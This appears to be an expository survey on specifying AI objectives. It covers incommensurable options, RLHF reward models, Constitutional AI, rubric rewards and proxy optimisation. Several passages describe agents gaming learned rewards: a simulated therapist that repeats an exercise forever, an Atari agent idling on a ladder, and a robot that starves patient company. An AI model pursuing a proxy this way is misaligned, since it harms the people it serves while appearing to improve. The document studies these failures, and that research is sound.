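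In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) keep the formula's original meaning but accept a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and learns a new policy at each stage. With probability 1, there is a stage after which every policy it produces is optimal. But that stage depends on the unknown probabilities, so an engineer watching the training can't tell whether the algorithm has reached it.

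## Comparing specification classes, and those that leave some options unranked

Markov rewards and temporal logic formulas can each express objectives that the other cannot. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 *specification classes*, each containing all the specifications that one formal language allows. Some classes can express every objective that either of these can, but they are probably too hard to optimise. None of the 17 can leave two policies unranked.

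### How the 17 classes compare

In this comparison, every specification ranks the stationary policies of an environment with finitely many states and actions. Class X can express class Y if, in every such environment, X can produce every policy ordering that Y can produce. A single ordering that Y can produce and X can't, in any one environment, is enough to show that X can't express Y. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 classes and prove an answer for all 289 ordered pairs, including each class paired with itself.

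This standard is generous because it lets designers write a new specification for each environment. Class X can pass even if none of its specifications works in every environment.

The table compares four familiar classes, using earlier examples.

| Class | How it scores a policy | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted total | The staff's whole ranking of the four corridor policies | A different corridor for each kind of sample |
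| Reward machine | The same, but rewards can depend on a finite memory | A different corridor for each kind of sample | Never entering the isolation ward |
| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Never entering the isolation ward | A preference about how the robot starts |
| LTL | Probability that the formula is true | Never entering the isolation ward | A strict ranking of three policies in a deterministic environment |

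Limit-average reward can express a permanent prohibition because it has no discounting. Suppose the robot gets one point for each step outside the isolation ward and can't leave the ward once it enters. If it never enters, its average is 1. If it has any fixed chance of entering at each step, it is certain to enter eventually, and its long-run average is 0. But no finite period affects the average, so a robot that wakes a whole ward on the way to its permanent post scores the same as one that gets there quietly.

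Reward machines include all Markov rewards. With that exception, each class in the table can express something that the others can't, and so can two less familiar classes. Regularised rewards depend partly on the policy's action probabilities, so they can rank a robot that tosses a coin to choose between corridors above every robot that doesn't. Outer nonlinear rewards apply a function to the expected total reward. They can treat all policies that deliver on time with at least 95% probability as equally good, which an ordinary score averaged over trajectories cannot.

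Some of the most expressive classes keep several rewards and combine them by a rule. It matters whether the rule applies before or after averaging. In the example of meals for two wards, the manager who cared about the lower average needs a rule that applies after averaging, and the one who cared about each day needs one that applies before.

Subramani and colleagues show that applying a rule to each trajectory is exactly as expressive as giving every trajectory an arbitrary number and averaging those numbers. Applying a rule to the averages is more expressive, because it can also handle thresholds like the 95% one. Ranking the lists of averages directly also allows absolute priority, which functions from policies to numbers can't always represent. But those functions, unlike rankings of averages, can distinguish policies that differ only in situations that never arise. Only the class of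 all complete rankings can express everything the others can, and it does so by definition.

### Why the most expressive classes look hard to optimise

Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the classes at the top can be optimised efficiently in general. They did not study this question, but their proofs suggest some reasons why this might be true.

The class that applies a rule to the averages reaches its full expressive power with a separate reward for every possible transition (a combination of state, action and next state). A small environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 transitions. Designers would have to write a rule for combining 40,000 totals, and the system would have to estimate them all.

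In theory, one reward is enough to assign an arbitrary number to each trajectory. The proof chooses a reward and discount factor that give every trajectory a different total, then uses a function to map each total to the desired number. However, some totals are so close together that a computer with finite precision can't tell them apart.

Learning is also harder without structure. Standard algorithms improve a policy after single steps because a discounted total splits into the current reward and the discounted value of what follows. An arbitrary score for a whole trajectory may not split this way. And if the designers rank policies one by one, with no pattern, trying one policy gives the system no information about the rest.

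Restricting the rules would make them more practical but could make them less expressive. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with continuous functions, limited precision or a cap on the number of rewards. They also note that some results change when policies can depend on the past. A reward machine can then distinguish two policies that match in how often they take each action in each state, which a ranking based only on those frequencies can't do.

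### None of the 17 can state an unranked pair

The study defines an objective as a complete and transitive ranking of policies. Thirteen of the classes give each policy a number, which guarantees completeness. The other four require designers to supply a complete ranking of policies or of something that describes them, such as their average totals. So none of the classes can express Raz's view of the two careers, including the one that can "express everything". Using several rewards doesn't change this, because the rule that combines them must still rank every pair.

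Subramani and colleagues conclude that, in an environment with finitely many possible trajectories, if no averaged score can produce a given ranking of lotteries over those trajectories, the ranking must violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of Continuity or Independence. Completeness isn't on that list because their definition of a ranking already guarantees it. The study therefore gives no evidence about whether designers need to leave options unranked.

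Incomplete rankings are mathematically ordinary, though, and Subramani and colleagues use one to compare the 17 classes. Neither LTL nor limit-average reward can express everything the other can, so they leave those two unranked and call such classes "expressively incommensurable". Other classes tie because each can express everything the other can. A ranking of policies could have the same form if the definition of an objective did not require completeness.

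### One choice under several specifications

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital robot that delivers blood and finds a person blocking its way. The robot can ask the person to move and wait for them to do so, or it can sound a loud horn. Suppose asking delays the delivery by 60 seconds, while the horn causes no delay but startles four people. The operating theatre is far away, so the horn isn't dangerous.

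**Pareto dominance** compares the plans on each good separately. Asking is better for quiet and the horn is better for speed, so the plans are unranked. Cutting the delay to 55 seconds makes asking better than before but still leaves it unranked against the horn, so Pareto dominance passes the small-improvement test. But it would also leave the plans unranked if asking took one second and the horn startled 300 people.

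**Rulebooks** add priorities between rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed them for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with 0 meaning no violation. Designers decide which rules take priority over others, and may leave some rules unordered. In examples from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), avoiding collisions takes priority over using turn signals correctly, while the safety of property and the safety of animals have no order between them.

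One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less. If neither the noise rule nor the delay rule takes priority, the robot's two plans are unranked, as under Pareto dominance. If the noise rule takes priority, asking is better however long the delay.

Rules can also have equal rank. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats ordinary weighted sums as the case in which all rules have equal rank. But this seems to require first combining the rules into one, which takes a trade-off rate that equal rank doesn't provide. The other 2026 paper notes that two outcomes tie in a rulebook only if they violate every rule equally, whereas a weighted sum can count 60 seconds of delay as equal to startling four people.

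Designers who use rulebooks don't have to leave options unranked. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) puts five driving rules, including rules on collisions, speed and arriving on time, in a single order of priority. It compares two planning methods on 150 recorded traffic scenarios. Both methods satisfied all five rules in most scenarios, and the order of the rules makes no difference when a car can satisfy them all.

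**Sets of utilities** can weigh different amounts against each other and still leave some options unranked. Suppose the hospital accepts any rate from 10 to 20 seconds of delay per startled person. Startling four people with the horn is then as bad as a delay of 40 to 80 seconds, while asking takes 60 seconds, so the plans are unranked. If the horn would startle 300 people, that is as bad as a delay of at least 3,000 seconds, and asking is clearly better. A rulebook with separate rules for noise and delay can't reproduce this pattern, because it either gives one of them absolute priority or has no rate at which to compare them.

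### Several formulas with priorities or weights

Grandi and colleagues express the robot's values as several LTL formulas and sort them into priority levels. Avoiding danger comes first and avoiding annoyance second. The robot's goals, reaching its destination and doing so without delay, normally come third, so it asks instead of using its horn. For an urgent delivery, the designers can move the goals above avoiding annoyance, and the robot then uses the horn. Near the operating theatre, where the horn is dangerous, it asks even if the delivery is urgent.

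Whether this method leaves some plans unranked depends on how it compares plans within a level. Suppose "never annoy anyone", "reach the destination" and "arrive without delay" share a level. Asking satisfies the first two, and using the horn satisfies the last two. Grandi and colleagues define two ways to compare such plans.

- **By inclusion**, one plan is better if it satisfies every formula the other does and at least one more. Neither plan here does, so they are unranked.
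- **By counting**, the plan that satisfies more formulas is better. Each satisfies two, so they tie.

The small-improvement test separates these two verdicts. Suppose the designers add the formula "thank anyone who moves" to the same level, and only an improved version of asking satisfies it. By counting, the improved plan beats the horn, three formulas to two. By inclusion, it is better than simply asking but still unranked with the horn.

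A smaller delay would not have counted as an improvement, because "arrive without delay" is false whether the robot loses 60 seconds or 55. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less suited to values that people satisfy by degrees.

Priority levels are meant to prevent the absurd results that inclusion and counting otherwise give. If a robot can avoid killing someone or avoid leaving a door open, but not both, neither inclusion nor counting favours saving the life. Priority levels fix this only when designers have put the two values on different levels.

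Finding the best plan is also difficult. Grandi and colleagues prove that comparing two plans is computationally easy, but that checking whether any plan satisfies all the values, or whether any plan beats a given one, is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm solves either problem efficiently in every case. Grandi and colleagues also claim that the robot can always explain a comparison by pointing to the value or values that decided it. But no value decides the comparison between an unranked pair, so the robot could only report the conflict.

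Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, suggest giving each norm a weight to fill the gaps where norms have the same priority or no order. In their tests, a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot can suspend any norm for a step for a penalty equal to the norm's weight, with later penalties discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The robot's weights are 40,000 for not injuring people, 200 for not damaging itself, 5 for not interrupting conversations and 1 for keeping the rooms clean.

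In one test, the robot finds broken glass while a person in the next room is probably on the phone. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, which carries a penalty of 200. Warning the person carries a penalty of 3.96 for the likely interruption, plus 100 for leaving the glass on the floor forever, because the discount factor is 0.99 and 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The robot therefore gives the warning. With a discount factor of 0.995, the penalty for warning would be about 204, and the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. The total makes every choice look settled, even when the choice depends on a number, such as the discount factor, that nobody chose for moral reasons.

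For the robot with the horn, if each 10 seconds of delay is one step and suspending the norm against delay carries a penalty of 1 per step, asking carries a total penalty of about 5.9. Using the horn is therefore better if the norm against startling people has a weight of 5, and asking is better if it has a weight of 6. The table compares these specifications with the others.

| Specification | Horn startles 4 people | Horn startles 300 people |
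|---|---|---|
| Pareto dominance | Unranked | Unranked |
| Rulebook, noise and delay unordered | Unranked | Unranked |
| Rulebook, noise above delay | Ask | Ask |
| Set of utilities, 10 to 20 seconds per person | Unranked | Ask |
| Formulas on one level, by inclusion | Unranked | Unranked |
| Formulas on one level, by counting | Tie | Tie |
| Weighted formulas, weight of 5 on noise | Horn | Horn |

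The last three rows don't change because "never startle anyone" is false in both cases. Designers could fix this by writing a separate formula for each person or each level of disturbance.

### Recognising a hard choice

Wang calls a choice hard if the options are unranked, and argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise such choices, which he calls the Identification Problem. A single score never leaves two options unranked, and the Pareto frontier doesn't distinguish unranked options from ties or clear preferences. For example, a shopper might be indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges, or might have no ranking between them. Both bundles are on the frontier in either case.

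Wang thinks this matters most because experts could agree completely on which values count and still accept several sets of weights. A system with one set of weights would then be misaligned with them, since it would treat a choice as settled when they agree that it isn't. He also thinks people would distrust an agent that never found a choice hard, as they might distrust Sartre's student if he had felt no difficulty. But he concedes that people have long relied on ordinary algorithms with the same limitation. An agent that always picks an acceptable option may deserve trust even if it can't recognise hard choices, so the first argument is stronger.

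Wang considers signals that might reveal a hard choice. If a system gives two actions almost equal probability, it may be unsure which is better, or the actions may be equally good, so this alone doesn't show that they are unranked. Language models can describe a choice as hard and discuss it at length, but Wang holds that they are playing the role of a decision-maker, not weighing objectives of their own. That argument is less convincing for an agent that actually books the trip. He also says that nobody can clearly distinguish unranked options from equality or uncertainty by studying choices alone. He is probably right about uncertainty, but the small-improvement test, which he uses himself, can help rule out equality.

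His proposed solution is an ensemble of models, each with its own precise weights for the objectives. It works like a set of utilities. The agent has a preference or is indifferent only if all the models agree, and if they disagree, the choice is hard.

The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. As Wang presents their view, two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. They compare a person's permissible rankings to the members of a jury, and conflicts among those rankings may explain why someone feels torn. On this account, several preferences may be permissible even when the person knows all the facts.

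Two models are enough to try this on the blocked robot. One counts each startled person as 10 seconds of delay and the other as 20.

| Plan | Cost at 10 seconds per person | Cost at 20 seconds per person |
|---|---|---|
| Horn | 40 | 80 |
| Ask, 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Ask, 55 seconds | 55 | 55 |
| Ask, 35 seconds | 35 | 35 |

The models rank asking and the horn differently, and they still do when the delay falls to 55 seconds, although both rank the shorter delay above the longer one. So the ensemble passes the small-improvement test. At 35 seconds, both models rank asking above the horn, and the choice is no longer hard.

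The further apart the ensemble's models are, the more an option can improve and still be unranked. With rates of 14.9 and 15.1 seconds per person, the horn would count as 59.6 or 60.4 seconds. Asking would still be unranked against the horn at 60 seconds but better at 59. Designers who choose the models therefore also decide which choices count as hard.

Ties are rare in such an ensemble. Two plans can tie under two models with different rates only if they involve the same delay and startle the same number of people. A hospital that is exactly indifferent between a 60-second delay and startling four people, but has no precise rate for other cases, could not express these preferences with the ensemble.

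Designers also can't tell from the disagreement alone what caused it. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, which assumes that one correct set of weights exists but is unknown. But an ensemble and a robust optimiser could use the same two models, and they would then flag the same choices. Wang's objection to near-equal probabilities applies here too. Disagreement indicates an unranked pair only if the designers already have reason to think both rates are permissible, not just that one of them might be correct. Wang doesn't test the proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

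### Acting without a ranking

Wang argues that even if an AI agent recognises a hard choice, it probably can't resolve it. He calls this the Resolution Problem. He defines resolving a choice as forming a preference through deliberation, without learning new facts, so tossing a coin doesn't count because it produces an action but no preference. People can reconsider their ends, and Sartre's student might have remade himself by deciding. Some AI systems can modify their own rewards, but Wang replies that they do so within procedures that people designed for their own purposes.

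It's unclear whether designers should want to solve it. Wang warns that an agent that changes its own objectives could become misaligned and harder to interpret, and that people may want to reserve some value trade-offs for themselves. In favour of solving it, he suggests that an agent could be accountable for a hard choice only if it resolved the choice itself, though he admits that many philosophers doubt AI agents can be accountable at all. The hospital is presumably responsible for how its delivery robot chooses, including any decision to use a coin toss.

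Separating the specification from the method of choosing answers a more practical objection, that leaving options unranked seems pointless because the robot has to do something. The specification rules out options that are worse than another available option, and a second rule selects among the rest. Designers can choose from several such rules.

**Random choice** is fast, takes little computation, and may spread a burden fairly. If the robot tosses a coin every time someone blocks its way, neither the people waiting for blood nor the people nearby always lose out. Wang thinks random choice is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but often inappropriate for choices as serious as the one Sartre's student faced. To avoid a loss like the one in the money pump, the robot can pick one permissible rate at random at the start of a task and keep it until the end.

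**Deferral** leaves the choice to a person. Chang recommends it for all hard choices, and Wang quotes her as writing that a machine should "halt its processing and await human input". Wang objects that a car handing over every hard choice would be dangerous and would defeat the purpose of automated driving.

If a nurse takes 300 seconds to answer the blocked robot, deferring causes that much delay and startles nobody. Asking the person to move also startles nobody and takes only 60 seconds, so every rate in the hospital's range favours asking over deferring. Designers can detect such cases by including deferral among the options the specification compares. Deferral works well for the traveller choosing a holiday, who may lose nothing by waiting a day.

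**A default** sets what the robot does whenever a choice is hard, such as taking the quieter plan. Staff can predict its behaviour and prepare for it. The specification still records that both plans were acceptable, though a critic might say that the gap has disappeared, because on this one choice the robot behaves exactly like one that ranks asking above the horn. The hospital can also change the default without changing its stated values.

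**A later human choice** can follow any of these when the robot has to act immediately. The robot picks a plan and records that the choice was hard, and the staff review it afterwards. They can't undo the noise or the delay, but they can change later choices. If they decide that a startled person should count for at least 16 seconds, the horn's total is between 64 and 80 seconds. Asking, at 60 seconds, is then better, and the choice is no longer hard. On the ignorance account, the staff may have come closer to the right rate, while on Chang's account, they may have committed themselves to one.

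Such a review depends on accurate records. If the log shows only that the robot asked 200 times, engineers who later train another system on that log may mistake the default for a preference that nobody at the hospital had.

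## How preference-trained reward models and written principles handle several values

Developers of language models use records much like that log, except that the choices come from people comparing answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that scores any answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The trade-off rate between values such as frankness and kindness comes from the annotators' choices, so nobody has to set it explicitly.

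### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, as Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Developers adjust the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

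Suppose a patient asks what a test result means. Answer A is blunt and complete, while answer B is gentle and leaves out the worst possibilities. If 100 annotators split 50:50 on which is better, the best-fitting reward model scores them equally, r(A) = r(B). But there are at least three possible explanations for the split.

- **A tie.** Every annotator thinks the answers are exactly equally good and picks one at random.
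- **An unranked pair.** Every annotator thinks that neither answer is better and that they aren't equally good, and picks one at random.
- **A dispute.** Half the annotators firmly prefer the blunt answer and half firmly prefer the gentle one.

Suppose we add A+, which is the blunt answer plus the phone number of a nurse who can explain more, and 90 of the 100 annotators choose A+ over A.

| Explanation | A+ over A | A over B | A+ over B |
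|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Unranked pair | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Dispute | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The Bradley-Terry model fits the tie exactly, with scores of 0 for A and B and 2.2 for A+. No scores fit the other two rows, for the same reason that no utility function could represent the judgments about Law, Law+ and Music. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit is about 0.58 for A+, 0 for B and −0.58 for A. The reward model then predicts that 64% of annotators will choose B over A and 64% will choose A+ over B, although annotators split evenly on both pairs.

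A language model that maximises these scores writes A+ every time. This does no harm if the answers are unranked, since A+ is one of the acceptable ones, but if the annotators disagree, half of them never get the kind of answer they want.

With more than two answers, pooling annotators' choices can also produce a ranking that most of them reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 result that RLHF on pooled choices is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks it above another. Let C be a vague reassurance. Suppose 60 annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so B comes first even though 60 annotators prefer A. Without C in the data, A would have won by 60 to 40. The rate between frankness and kindness therefore depends partly on which other answers are in the dataset.

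### Asking about unranked pairs

Wang argues that even one person's choice is ambiguous. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily between unranked options, or may have found the choice hard and then formed a preference by deliberating. He concludes that training on preference data is reliable only if people always have a preference.

Wang doubts that letting annotators mark two answers as incommensurable would be a workable remedy on a large scale. The questionnaire would need separate options for "equally good" and "incommensurable", since "no preference" covers both. Few people have the concept of incommensurability, and distinguishing it from indifference or uncertainty takes careful thought. A small panel of experts could perhaps do it, but they wouldn't represent the public.

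Annotators may not need to understand the concept, however. A questionnaire could offer "neither seems better" as a reply and use A+, a slightly improved version of A, for the small-improvement test, which can rule out a tie. The same questions would show when annotators disagree, because each would name a favourite. This takes three comparisons instead of one, and developers have to link each person's answers. The test still can't rule out that an annotator doesn't know which answer is better, and developers would need something other than a single score to store the result, such as Wang's ensemble.

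### Narrow tasks and general assistants

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still think a scalar reward can be appropriate in a narrow context, such as buying groceries, planning travel or solving mathematics homework, where people are usually willing to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. Annotators in RLHF mostly make judgments of this limited kind, such as how well an answer follows the instructions rather than how good it is for the user's life as a whole.

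Problems arise when a system uses such scores across contexts. Someone who wants short answers while shopping may want long ones about a diagnosis, and neither preference shows how much this person values brevity in general. Developers could train a separate reward model for each value and change the weights with the context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as combining solutions to several narrow problems, and warn that a system might gain by steering people into a context where high scores are easier to get.

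A narrow context doesn't guarantee a complete ranking either. Travel planning is on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' list of easy cases, yet Wang's traveller can't rank Lisbon and Barcelona. A single number seems safe in this context because little is at stake, so an arbitrary choice does no harm.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that general assistants should instead follow the standards that suit their role. A good assistant recognizes when a choice is hard and helps the person make an informed decision without presenting one option as the best. They argue that RLHF already works partly this way, since annotators often judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

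Wang objects that the standards for a role can also leave options unranked. A good assistant is both frank and kind, so those standards may not rank the blunt and gentle answers. He adds that preference data will remain important because there is so much of it, and that the alternatives rely more on experts and are less democratic.

His first objection is right about decisions the assistant can't hand over. The assistant can leave the choice of treatment to the patient, but it has to choose how to word its answer. The role-based proposal still helps with choices that belong to the user, where the assistant can stay neutral.

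### When a reward model mistakes means for ends

Choices can also mislead a reward model when only one thing matters to the person choosing. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant can't tell from this choice whether she likes the taste, in which case it should cook vegetables more often, or dislikes them and eats them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

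They use a three-state example to show how much damage this confusion can do. We can picture the example as a clinic where an AI therapist treats one patient at a time.

- **Waiting for a patient** has a reward of 0. At each step, a patient arrives with a small probability ε if the therapist accepts patients.
- **An unpleasant exercise** has a reward of −1. The therapist can repeat it or move on to the cure.
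- **The cure** has a large reward M, after which the clinic goes back to waiting.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a therapist that always moves on averages about 0.97 per step. Suppose the reward model gives the exercise 5 points, a twentieth of the reward for a cure, because people value exercises as a step towards a cure. Repeating the exercise forever then scores 5 per step, while curing patients scores about 1.03. The therapist that maximises this proxy never cures anyone, and its true average is −1, the worst possible.

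Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion with a number β between 0 and 1. Up to a change of scale, the proxy is

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where the value of a state is the reward one can expect from there onwards, compared with the long-run average, if the agent acts optimally. Their Theorem 1 says that for any fixed minimum of β above zero, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. The reason is that the cure is valuable but rarely available, while the exercise is always available.

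The second theorem shows how RLHF can cause the confusion. The standard fitting method assumes that people compare only the rewards within the two sequences they see. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, and the comparisons cover single steps, then with unlimited data the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. This is the extreme case, β = 1. By the third theorem, the therapist then repeats the exercise forever, even if the reward for a cure is only slightly larger than the penalty for an exercise. When ε = 0.01, this happens for any M above about 1.01.

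The theorems about bad outcomes cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real reward models. But they point to similar behaviour in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

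Rewarding a means to an end can lead a system to pursue the means instead of the end. This danger is probably greater for agents that act over many steps than for chatbots, because a reward model that scores one finished answer gives a chatbot no rewarded action to repeat. The danger also complicates the natural advice to list more values when an objective seems incomplete, since a means listed as a value in its own right competes with the end it was supposed to serve.

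### Where written principles do their weighing

Written principles seem to avoid the ambiguity of people's choices between answers, because developers state what they want. In Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and developers train it on the revisions.

Suppose the list includes "be helpful" and "be harmless", and a user who claims to be a security expert asks for code that finds weaknesses in software. Being helpful means writing the code, but being harmless may mean refusing, since the user could be an attacker. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that such a list contains the conflict but no way to resolve it, so the model has to learn an implicit weighting during training. Spizzirri considers this worse than an explicit weighting because even the designers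 can't read it.

Wang likewise says the trade-offs happen in training, where reward models still combine the objectives into one number. *Mind the Gap* (2026) adds that annotators also use their own judgment, since they have to rank answers when the principles conflict or give too little guidance.

Bao and colleagues criticize scalar rewards because a high score for helpfulness can hide a serious breach of safety. They list Constitutional AI as a possible remedy because it can give some principles priority over others. But this still requires weighing the principles, since someone has to decide how much risk is enough to trigger the priority. Almost any security code carries some risk, so a model that gave harmlessness absolute priority over helpfulness would refuse nearly every request.

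Spizzirri claims more broadly that if Berlin is right about incommensurable values, no utility function can represent human values completely. This follows only if some options are unranked. The lack of a common unit is not enough, as the hospital staff's ranking showed. If some options are unranked, several weightings may be acceptable, and if a model has learned one of them, using it is not a mistake. The more serious complaint is that nobody can check whether the learned weighting is one of the acceptable ones.

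Developers can indirectly check how a model weighs values by testing it on conflicts between them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes the responses of twelve leading models to more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values. The tests exposed contradictions between principles and passages too vague to show which response was better. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often. The study recommends that developers look for such disagreements and clarify the principles involved. This is probably the best reply to Spizzirri, because it gives people specific cases to discuss instead of a hidden weighting. However, it could miss conflicts that all the models settle in the same bad way.

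In reply to a similar proposal, Spizzirri argues that rules for resolving conflicts between values are themselves values, so they either need further rules or end in an arbitrary choice. That is true, but a transplant network also has to settle on a rate without proof that it is right. If the choice is public and within the acceptable range, calling it arbitrary isn't much of an objection. Spizzirri also concedes that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, which is close to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' view of narrow contexts.

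A small test by Bao and colleagues suggests that current models often settle conflicts without mentioning them. They wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting objectives, disagreement between affected groups or missing information, and collected 364 responses from four models. Only 13.7% of the responses fully recognised the problem and handled it suitably, for example by asking whether the user had authorisation. Including partial successes raises this to 27.2%. The prompts were synthetic and the researchers chose the standard for success, so the figures don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

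### Scoring rubrics

A rubric breaks "a good answer" into separate criteria that a judge, usually another language model, can check one by one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula for the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. The weights make the trade-off rates between criteria visible again.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a weighted sum of rubric scores with a judge that weighs the criteria itself. They had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, guided by reference answers, and then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with each method.

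- **Explicit weighting.** A judge model checks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding known pitfalls.
- **Implicit weighting.** The judge sees the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

One of their medical prompts is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood. Recommending a safe dose is an essential criterion, explaining why doctors correct the acidity only partly at first is an important one, and interpreting a laboratory value is optional. Under the explicit weights, an answer that only recommends a safe dose gets 1.0 points, the same as an answer that gives the explanation and interprets the laboratory value but doesn't recommend a safe dose.

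The implicit method did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, it scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may reflect that judge's biases. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret and control but sometimes brittle. The implicit method hides the trade-off rates inside the judge, much as Constitutional AI hides them inside the trained model.

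In a further test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the choice of weights seemed to matter less than the choice of criteria.

| Rubric used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| All criteria, with importance labels | 37.2% |
| All criteria, without importance labels | 38.8% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Dropping the labels did not lower the score, while dropping the less important criteria lowered it by 2.3 points. This is some evidence that leaving values out is worse than weighting them roughly, at least for medical answers where the criteria seldom conflict.

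*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller experiment with 402 prompts and an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria per prompt. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data, then fell over the next two. On 81 prompts held back for validation, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. An answer that meets every criterion ranks first under any positive weights, so the weights affect which answer ranks first only when no available answer meets them all.

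*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) claims that rubrics outperform scalar rewards because they preserve feedback on each dimension. The judge's separate verdicts do preserve this feedback, and developers can read them. But if the training algorithm receives only a weighted sum of the verdicts, it is still training on a scalar reward. Bao and colleagues recommend keeping a separate reward for each objective so that developers can see which objective a model has sacrificed. The system still needs a rule for combining these rewards to choose a single answer.

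Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, also criticise summed points for giving different patterns of verdicts the same reward. They use an existing statistical method that treats each verdict as evidence about one underlying quality and gives more weight to criteria that better distinguish the answers being compared. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, this scored an average of 1.7 points higher than a standard training method across four sets of medical, scientific and general tasks. The method assumes that meeting any criterion indicates higher overall quality. That is reasonable for a dosage calculation, but less so for the patient's test result, where a franker answer may be less kind.

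## How leaving out a value turns optimisation against it

Suppose a rubric for medical answers has no criterion for kindness. Two answers that differ only in tone then get the same score, which may do no harm, since the model could still write the kinder one. But reassurance takes up space. If the rubric rewards extra facts and penalises length, the model scores higher when it replaces the reassurance with a fact. In general, an optimiser loses nothing by giving up a good that its objective omits. If that good also uses resources that could go to goods the objective counts, the optimiser does best by giving up as much of it as possible.

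### Nine hours of a robot's day

A hospital robot can work for nine hours a day. It spends a hours on deliveries, b hours on cleaning and c hours keeping patients company. The hospital cares about all three, and the true value of a day is

ln a + ln b + ln c, where a + b + c = 9.

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as a quantity grows, and falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero. An extra hour of company is therefore worth much more when patients get very little than when they already get plenty. The hospital cannot measure company, so its engineers tell the robot to maximise the proxy ln a + ln b.

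| Deliveries, cleaning, company (hours) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7 | 0.00 | 1.95 |
| 2, 2, 5 | 1.39 | 3.00 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 2.20 | 3.30 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 4.45, 4.45, 0.1 | 2.99 | 0.68 |
| 4.495, 4.495, 0.01 | 3.01 | −1.60 |

If the robot starts with seven hours of company, the proxy and the true value both rise until each task gets three hours. After that the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, which is a *proxy optimisation failure*. The last step in the table takes only about five minutes away from company, but it lowers the true value by 2.28 while raising the proxy by 0.02. Every further tenfold cut in company lowers the true value by about another 2.3, while the proxy can never rise above 3.01. Engineers who track only the proxy would see small improvements throughout.

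### The general model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out the general conditions under which this happens. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, each of which people want more of. True value, U, is a continuous function that rises with every attribute. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for a shared resource. Each attribute has a lower bound.

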